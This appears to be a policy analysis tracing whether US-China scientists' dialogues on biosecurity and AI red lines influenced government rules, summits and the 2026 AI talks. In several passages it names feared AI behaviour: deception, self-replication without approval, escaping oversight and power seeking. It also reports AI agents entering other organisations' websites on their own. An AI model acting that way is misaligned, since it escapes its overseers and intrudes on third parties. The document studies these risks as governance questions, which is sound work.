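The working group is also negotiating a body to advise members on new science, which resembles the advisory mechanism that INHR recommended in December 2025. INHR and its endorsers were supporting something that governments had already begun. The review conference had decided three years earlier to develop such a mechanism, after Switzerland, Russia and others submitted proposals for one.

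By August 2026, negotiators had agreed that the advisory body would report to members every year and that its experts would serve as individuals. That would give scientists a regular official channel, which none of the dialogues can offer.

Opening the August session, Meyer cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. The London scientists had described the same development in April, but Meyer did not mention them and could have learned of it elsewhere, so the similarity does not show that they influenced him.

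### Who has used the guidelines

Outside the treaty meetings, the record consists mostly of scientific organisations passing the guidelines on.

- The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them and sent them to its member academies. The International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology also sent them to its members.
- The World Health Organization appears to have cited them in its guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences. Tianjin University says the framework refers to them as "high-level".
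- Shang and Dando (2022), in *Biosecurity education in support of the Tianjin Guidelines*, presented a survey of biosecurity teaching at the review conference.
- INHR's experts cited them as a precedent for codes of conduct covering AI and biology.
- Four states, China, Pakistan, Brazil and North Macedonia, sponsored them in Geneva.

The WHO citation is the most significant, if Tianjin University describes it correctly, because health ministries use WHO guidance when they write their own rules. But none of these involved a government or university changing a rule. In their April 2022 paper, China, Pakistan and Brazil said they "fully subscribe" to the guidelines, but gave no example of a national law or university code that had adopted them.

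Chemical societies built the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists into professional training in the years after their release. Gronvall, Wang and colleagues attributed part of that success to support from the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. They hoped that endorsement by members of the Biological Weapons Convention would do the same for biology. Their argument is plausible, but that convention has no comparable organisation, so even if its members had fully endorsed the biosecurity proposals in 2022, someone else would have had to get them into professional training.

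The guidelines are voluntary and broad, so laboratories may also follow them without saying so. A university that adds a biosecurity lecture or reviews a risky experiment more carefully has little reason to announce where the idea came from. The guidelines could have had more practical influence than has been recorded, but nobody can measure it without asking the laboratories.

### Rules on DNA and RNA orders

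NTI and CACDA called for mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening in February 2026, and the London scientists did the same in April. ChinaTalk found that neither the United States nor China required it nationally that year. The British and European entries in the table are from 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date.

| Jurisdiction | Law or policy | Must DNA companies screen? | Evidence of a link to the dialogues |
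|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House framework of April 2024 for buyers who spend federal research money; President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 | No; the pressure comes through conditions on funding | None; President Biden ordered the framework in October 2023 |
| China | Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, which requires traceable purchases of listed equipment and biological agents | No general duty | None; the law predates both texts |
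| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance of October 2024 | No; the guidance is voluntary | Resemblance only, and it predates both texts |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, with checks on sensitive products and their buyers | Only if the European Parliament and member states adopt it | Resemblance only, and it predates both texts |

Every measure in the table came before the two joint texts, so none can be a response to them. The experts' earlier talks, which began in 2024, and any briefings they gave their governments probably had little influence on the American framework. Biden's order came months before NTI and CACDA first met, and the framework appeared in the same month as that meeting. For Britain and the EU, no account of the dialogues describes any contact with the officials who wrote the rules.

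Governments may have influenced the dialogue rather than the other way round. By 2026 official support for screening was growing in Washington, London and Brussels, so a joint call for it was fairly safe for both organisations, particularly since the call left the details to each country's law. CACDA works close to the Chinese government and would probably not have signed the word "mandatory" if officials had strongly objected. Its signature may be better evidence of what Beijing would accept than of what it learned from the Americans.

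A new screening rule would also be better evidence of the dialogues' influence in China than in the West, where governments had been moving towards screening without help from any dialogue and American biosecurity groups can lobby their own officials directly. If China made screening compulsory and CACDA or the Tianjin centre had helped draft the rule, their involvement would be evidence that the dialogues had contributed. The case would be stronger if the rule reflected something specific to the joint discussions, such as checks on customers as well as on sequences. Without such evidence, a Chinese screening law would have too many possible explanations, including a domestic interest in keeping dangerous DNA away from criminals.

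#### The AI companies' call for laws

Any legislation from mid-2026 onwards could well be a response to AI company leaders rather than to the scientists' statements. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people from using AI to create biological weapons. They warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions in biotechnology. Semafor noted that the three are rivals who have publicly disagreed on many issues.

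The London scientists had made a similar comparison two months earlier, but both groups were probably looking at the same kind of test results, so the similarity does not show that the London statement influenced the companies. The companies run such tests on their own models and had been adding safeguards against biological misuse since 2025.

The three men also have more influence over legislators than the scientists do. They run companies that governments want to keep at home, and their demand is striking because it concerns their own products. If the US Congress passes a biosecurity law after June 2026, its members are far more likely to have heard about the danger from Amodei or Altman than from a two-page text by NTI and CACDA. To credit the dialogues with influencing the law, someone would have to find a reference to the joint text in a committee report, a ministerial speech or a drafter's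 recollection.

The company heads' demand was also different. Semafor describes it as a call for laws against AI-made weapons and does not mention screening. Such laws could regulate AI models, DNA makers, or both. A law that required testing of AI models but not screening of DNA orders would meet part of the company heads' demand but not the most specific request from NTI and CACDA.

### Mirror life and oversight of risky research

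No government appears to have passed a law against making mirror organisms, which NTI and CACDA said nobody should ever create. The Biological Weapons Convention already bars states from making them as weapons, because it covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production".

The treaty does not forbid scientists to make the same bacterium for peaceful research, although its escape could be just as dangerous. NTI and CACDA wanted to ban making it for any purpose, which would need new rules. The working group's October 2025 draft encourages states to prevent the "intentional misuse of biology arising from emerging and converging technologies". That wording is broad enough to cover mirror life and AI, but it mentions neither and applies only to misuse.

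A ban on making mirror organisms might be one of the easier proposals to adopt. Nobody has made such an organism yet, so no company or army would have to give one up. Either government could act alone without falling behind in anything it is known to want. Neither seems to have done so, probably more because the subject is new than because of opposition.

The request for joint standards on risky research is at an earlier stage. NTI and CACDA wanted experts to write the standards first, and none seem to have appeared yet, so governments have nothing to adopt.

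China and the United States each have their own rules. China's Biosecurity Law sorts biotechnology research by level of risk and requires approval or registration for the more dangerous kinds. In the United States, Trump's order of May 2025 called for a new policy on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. It also ended federal funding for such experiments in "countries of concern", naming China as an example. American officials were thus tightening oversight partly by cutting ties with Chinese laboratories. Nine months later, NTI and CACDA proposed that experts from the two countries write the rules together.

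## What governments did with the AI red line

At the end of February 2024, ten days before the scientists met in Beijing, a Chinese standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services that covered most of the risks they would warn about. The committee, TC260, drafts technical standards on cybersecurity under the country's internet regulator. Most of the document deals with illegal content and training data. In one passage, the committee asks companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

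Every Beijing red line except the one on power seeking has a rough counterpart in that passage, so Chinese officials who later mentioned weapons, deception or self-replication did not necessarily get the idea from the scientists. The committee's request was much weaker than the scientists' prohibitions, however, because it asked only for attention to these risks and set no limits.

### Chinese guidance on weapons knowledge

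TC260 addressed weapons again in September 2024 in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and suggested remedies. The framework warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It came out six months after the Beijing meeting, so someone who had read only these two texts might conclude that TC260 had adopted the meeting's red line.

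The wording is much closer to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which defined the models it covered partly by their ability to lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons. The Beijing scientists wrote of "actors" in general and mentioned only design. Both the order and the Chinese text next list cyberattacks that automatically find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets. The Chinese drafters very probably worked from the American order or from something based on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after its phrasing had appeared in Chinese guidance.

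The framework recommends that developers screen training data strictly to exclude sensitive material on these weapons, and that they get better at tracing how people use their systems. The scientists in London asked for much the same filtering in April 2026, about a year and a half after Chinese officials did.

A second version, in September 2025, gave the loss of control over weapons knowledge its own entry. It says that developers train models on broad collections of text, which include the basic theory behind these weapons, and that a model that can also look up further documents might help extremists or terrorists gain the ability to make one.

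The third version of the framework came out on 14 September 2026. The next day a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), Guo pointed to the new framework, which he said updated the classification of AI risks and suggested changes to technical and other measures. He said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not mention biological weapons or any statement by scientists.

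The first two versions are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Neither cites the Beijing statement. They are good evidence that Chinese officials take AI's contribution to weapons seriously, but weak evidence that the scientists persuaded them to.

### Contact with Chinese officials

The scientists presented their red lines to unnamed senior officials in Beijing, but the Chinese government did not announce that it had sent the text anywhere. The official record is much clearer for the Tianjin Guidelines, which an ambassador forwarded to the United Nations.

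The red lines could have reached official rules through the China AI Safety and Development Association, since three of its leading figures, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, signed them. Evidence for this would require that one of the three helped draft an official rule containing one of the lines. The association's advisory work could include such drafting without outsiders knowing.

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory borrowed the scientists' vocabulary most clearly. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The framework's "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings resemble the Beijing red lines and the early-warning thresholds that the scientists proposed in Venice. The laboratory co-hosted the scientists' fourth meeting the same month.

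The laboratory also tested existing models against these lines. It reported that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had reached the yellow line for biology and chemistry. This testing is close to what the Beijing signatories wanted researchers to do. However, the laboratory is not a regulator, and its framework is a recommendation to developers.

Political leaders have spoken more generally. Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" is closer to the Beijing red lines on self-replication and power seeking than to the one on weapons. The chair's statement from the 2026 AI conference in Shanghai did address terrorist misuse, but governments had their own reasons to raise it, because a 2004 Security Council resolution already obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

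### The Seoul summit of May 2024

The government text that most resembles the Beijing red lines came from Seoul ten weeks later, and China did not sign it. Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit there on 21 and 22 May 2024, the successor to the one at Bletchley. In a joint statement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised severe risks from AI that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. They also named as a risk systems that escape human oversight through deception, or that copy and adapt themselves "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing signatories had said that no system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

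The ministers' statement closely resembles the scientists', though no minister credited them. Yoshua Bengio could plausibly have carried the language from one meeting to the other, since he signed in Beijing and chaired the international scientific report prepared for the summit. But American AI developers and testers had been writing about autonomous replication and help with biological weapons since 2023, and any ministry drafting a statement could have taken both ideas from them.

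The Chinese government took part in the ministers' session but did not join their statement, the only intergovernmental text that treated help with these weapons as a possible threshold for AI. It had also not signed the leaders' declaration the day before.

Some Chinese companies went further than their government. Zhipu AI was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, two months after its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in Beijing. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, was among the executives who had heard the scientists present their text. The companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments do not require one for weapons.

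The ministers had planned to work out proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. The three Chinese companies had committed to publish their frameworks by that summit but had not done so.

### Weapons-related duties in European and American law

The Beijing meeting could have had little influence on the European Union's AI Act. Negotiators agreed the act's main terms in December 2023, and the European Parliament adopted it on 13 March 2024, two days after the meeting ended. The text already listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that the largest general-purpose models might pose, including lower barriers to designing and acquiring weapons. It requires providers of such models to evaluate them and reduce the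 risks.

The evidence is better for the code of practice that explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Bengio chaired the group responsible for technical measures to reduce risks. Every signatory must assess four risks. One is significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the others are cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

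The code also comes closer than any other official text to the burden of proof that the Beijing scientists proposed, since companies that sign it agree not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable. Bengio, a co-founder of IDAIS, helped write an official document that contains two of the scientists' central ideas. But he was one of several chairs, he held these views before he went to Beijing, and the act had already fixed the list of weapons. The code's drafting is therefore evidence of his influence, but only indirectly of the joint statement's. None of the main developers that signed at the start were Chinese.

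In the United States, the states acted before Congress did. A bill introduced in California in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting, would have held developers responsible for preventing mass casualties from weapons made with their models' help. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly supported it, but the governor vetoed it that September. A year later California enacted a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

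California's legislators also set a baseline for uplift, which the scientists had left open. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so the baseline does not move when better models come out. The law still does not define how much assistance is expert-level, and a developer can comply by publishing an honest account of a large risk.

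| Text | Date | Help with weapons that it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Substantially lower barriers for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use them | Developers report test results to the government; revoked in January 2025 |
| IDAIS-Beijing statement | March 2024 | A substantial increase in anyone's ability to design them | No AI system should provide it |
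| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | Meaningful assistance to non-state actors, for chemical and biological weapons | Ministers work towards thresholds |
| China's first governance framework | September 2024 | Much lower requirements for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use them | Voluntary data filtering and tracing of use |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Significantly lower barriers or significantly greater impact | Companies that sign must judge the risk acceptable before release |
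| California's law | September 2025 | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing them | Large developers publish their safety plans and can be fined for breaches |

Only the scientists said that AI should not have the capability at all. The governments asked for disclosure, assessment or effort, and their texts mostly refer to lower barriers for non-experts, the wording of the 2023 American order. The Beijing text seems to be one product of a discussion already under way in several capitals rather than its origin.

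### Government testing of models

Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute by November 2023 and announced before the Beijing meeting that it would test whether models help with chemical and biological attacks. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is the most developed government program for the kind of testing the scientists requested, but it came out of the Bletchley summit. Britain's plans for an AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in autumn 2026, extend work begun several years earlier.

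American testing has a similar history. Biden's order led to agreements with developers and, in November 2024, to a taskforce on nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The Trump administration renamed the institute in charge, dropping the word "safety", but kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among its priorities. The two administrations agreed on little else about AI, which suggests that the demand for such tests comes from the security agencies, and they probably did not need a statement from scientists to see why the tests matter.

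Official testing matters most for the nuclear part of the red line, where there is almost no public research. Checking whether a chatbot's advice on a warhead is correct requires knowing the right answer, which is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. The agency and Anthropic later built a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. No international body could easily do this work, because a government would have to tell it how warheads are made.

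The Shanghai laboratory's results are still the closest thing to official Chinese testing that outsiders can read. The two countries would have to exchange testing methods to develop a common test, and governments did not put that on an agenda until 2026.

### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

At their California summit in November 2023, four months before the scientists drew their red lines, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the White House and the State Department. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese team, which also included people from the science ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency. The scientists' text had been presented in March, so any of the delegates might have seen it by then.

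Nothing published after the talks suggests that the two governments discussed the AI red line. They issued separate short accounts rather than a joint statement, and neither account mentions the red lines or AI's help with making weapons. No second round of talks took place while Biden was in office.

The only concrete commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because this commitment involves both AI and weapons of mass destruction, readers can easily mistake it for a version of the Beijing red line on weapons.

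The presidents' Lima statement concerns who decides to fire a weapon that a state already has, whereas the scientists' Beijing red line concerns whether an AI system helps somebody design one. The Lima statement therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that teaches a terrorist group to build a crude nuclear device, which would cross the Beijing line. If a nuclear power handed its launch decisions to software, it would break the Lima commitment without crossing the Beijing line. The presidents also left out biological and chemical weapons.

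The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, an unofficial channel for talks on military AI, began five years before the Lima meeting. In December 2020, Fu Ying and John Allen, then the president of Brookings, published a joint article calling on China and the United States to discuss limits on AI in weapons.

The Track II talks are not needed to explain the American half of the commitment, since the United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China's position changed in Lima, and any contribution from the talks would have come through what Chinese participants told their own government. Nobody involved has published an account of that. The talks took place early enough to have influenced China, but the official American request is sufficient to explain the change without them.

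### The AI dialogue of September 2026

Government talks on AI resumed under Trump, led by economic officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of incidents affecting national security. He also wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Something like the weapons red line would be an obvious fit for a list of common threats. American export controls were not on the agenda.

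Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue and contrasted them with Trump's public rejection of such guardrails. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier, so these talks were the first of a new series.

At the summit the presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry describing an exchange of views on the "risks and benefits related to AI", with the next round in November. The White House gave a similar account but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".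 The two sides also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

Who leads the dialogue may matter as much as its wording. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Bessent and He chaired the first session and that the two sides were preparing the next one within their trade consultations. Scientists and biosecurity experts had spent years building contacts with diplomats and arms control officials. Trade negotiators have little reason to know about the red lines unless those officials tell them.

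Beijing had also become less receptive to parts of the scientists' plan. In the weeks before the summit, some heads of American AI companies called for slower development on safety grounds, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed this as "fear-mongering". Requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release would also slow them down. A narrow limit on help with weapons might not, at least for companies whose models are far from that limit, so Beijing would probably find it easier to accept.

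#### What the incident channel could do about weapons

By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that when Bessent outlined the channel in prepared remarks a few days earlier, he did not say whether it was operational.

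The channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gave the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents had recently got into other organisations' websites. Without a channel, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

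A channel for reporting incidents is useful, but it is used only after something has gone wrong, while the red line was meant to keep the capability from existing. The channel could carry a warning that a group had used AI to work on a pathogen if the governments counted that as an incident, but they have not published a definition. Stephen Wu, an investor who raised the problem with the news agency AFP, suggested a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash as examples, and did not mention biology.

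#### Biological misuse and the November agenda

Bessent set out the American aims for November in a New York speech on the 10th to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial dialogues. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to establish the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these aims mentions biology or weapons.

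Three unnamed people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that further planned talks would deal with potential misuse of AI, which could include biological weapons. AFP listed people using AI to help build bioweapons among the risks of shared concern, but that was the agency's own summary of what was at stake. Neither government had publicly put biological misuse on the agenda.

The two governments are most likely to take up the red line through talks on pre-release testing. American and British testers already check whether models give dangerous help with biology, so an exchange of best practices would omit much of their work if it left biology out. It would also be the first time the two governments had discussed what the Beijing scientists wanted from researchers, a way to tell whether a model had crossed a line. The working group that NTI and Concordia AI formed in August could give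 officials common terms, although its members may discuss only public information.

In the magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026) made a similar argument to a Chinese audience, proposing that the US-China dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The Beijing signatories had demanded this in March 2024. If the dialogue adopts it, the scientists can claim to have called for it early, but showing that they influenced the decision would require finding their text in briefing papers.

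### The Shenzhen meeting and human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, though his descriptions of the agreement varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions", but also as referring to "major military actions" and to not launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but might comply with the other two.

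China's published account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The passage does not mention the armed forces or an agreement.

If Bessent is right, the presidents widened the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. This would be a real step, but like the Lima commitment, it concerns who gives the order and would not stop an AI system from helping someone make a weapon. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

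On his return, Trump made a broader announcement, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". This was a reversal for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. A limit on AI help with weapons is one possible guardrail, and perhaps the least controversial, but Trump's statement does not yet commit either government to it.

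United Daily News reported that the next dialogue session would be held on 27 November, when officials could begin to fill in the details. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP not to expect an arms control treaty for AI "for the foreseeable future".

### Market access without the audit

The plan to make market access depend on an international audit has had the least effect of anything in the Beijing text. No government has proposed this. The United States and China both restrict trade in AI, but for reasons of rivalry and national security.

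Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The same week, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on secure AI supply chains. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive groups. Chinese scientific societies had made this complaint in nearly the same words in April.

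Washington's restrictions depend on who the buyer is, so a Chinese company would gain nothing under them by proving that its model could not help a terrorist. That removes the incentive the scientists' enforcement plan relied on. To restore it, the two governments would have to agree to reward companies for passing a safety test, but Bessent has said that American chip restrictions will stay in place. He and Trump are due to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the unfinished business officials have mentioned is mostly about tariffs.
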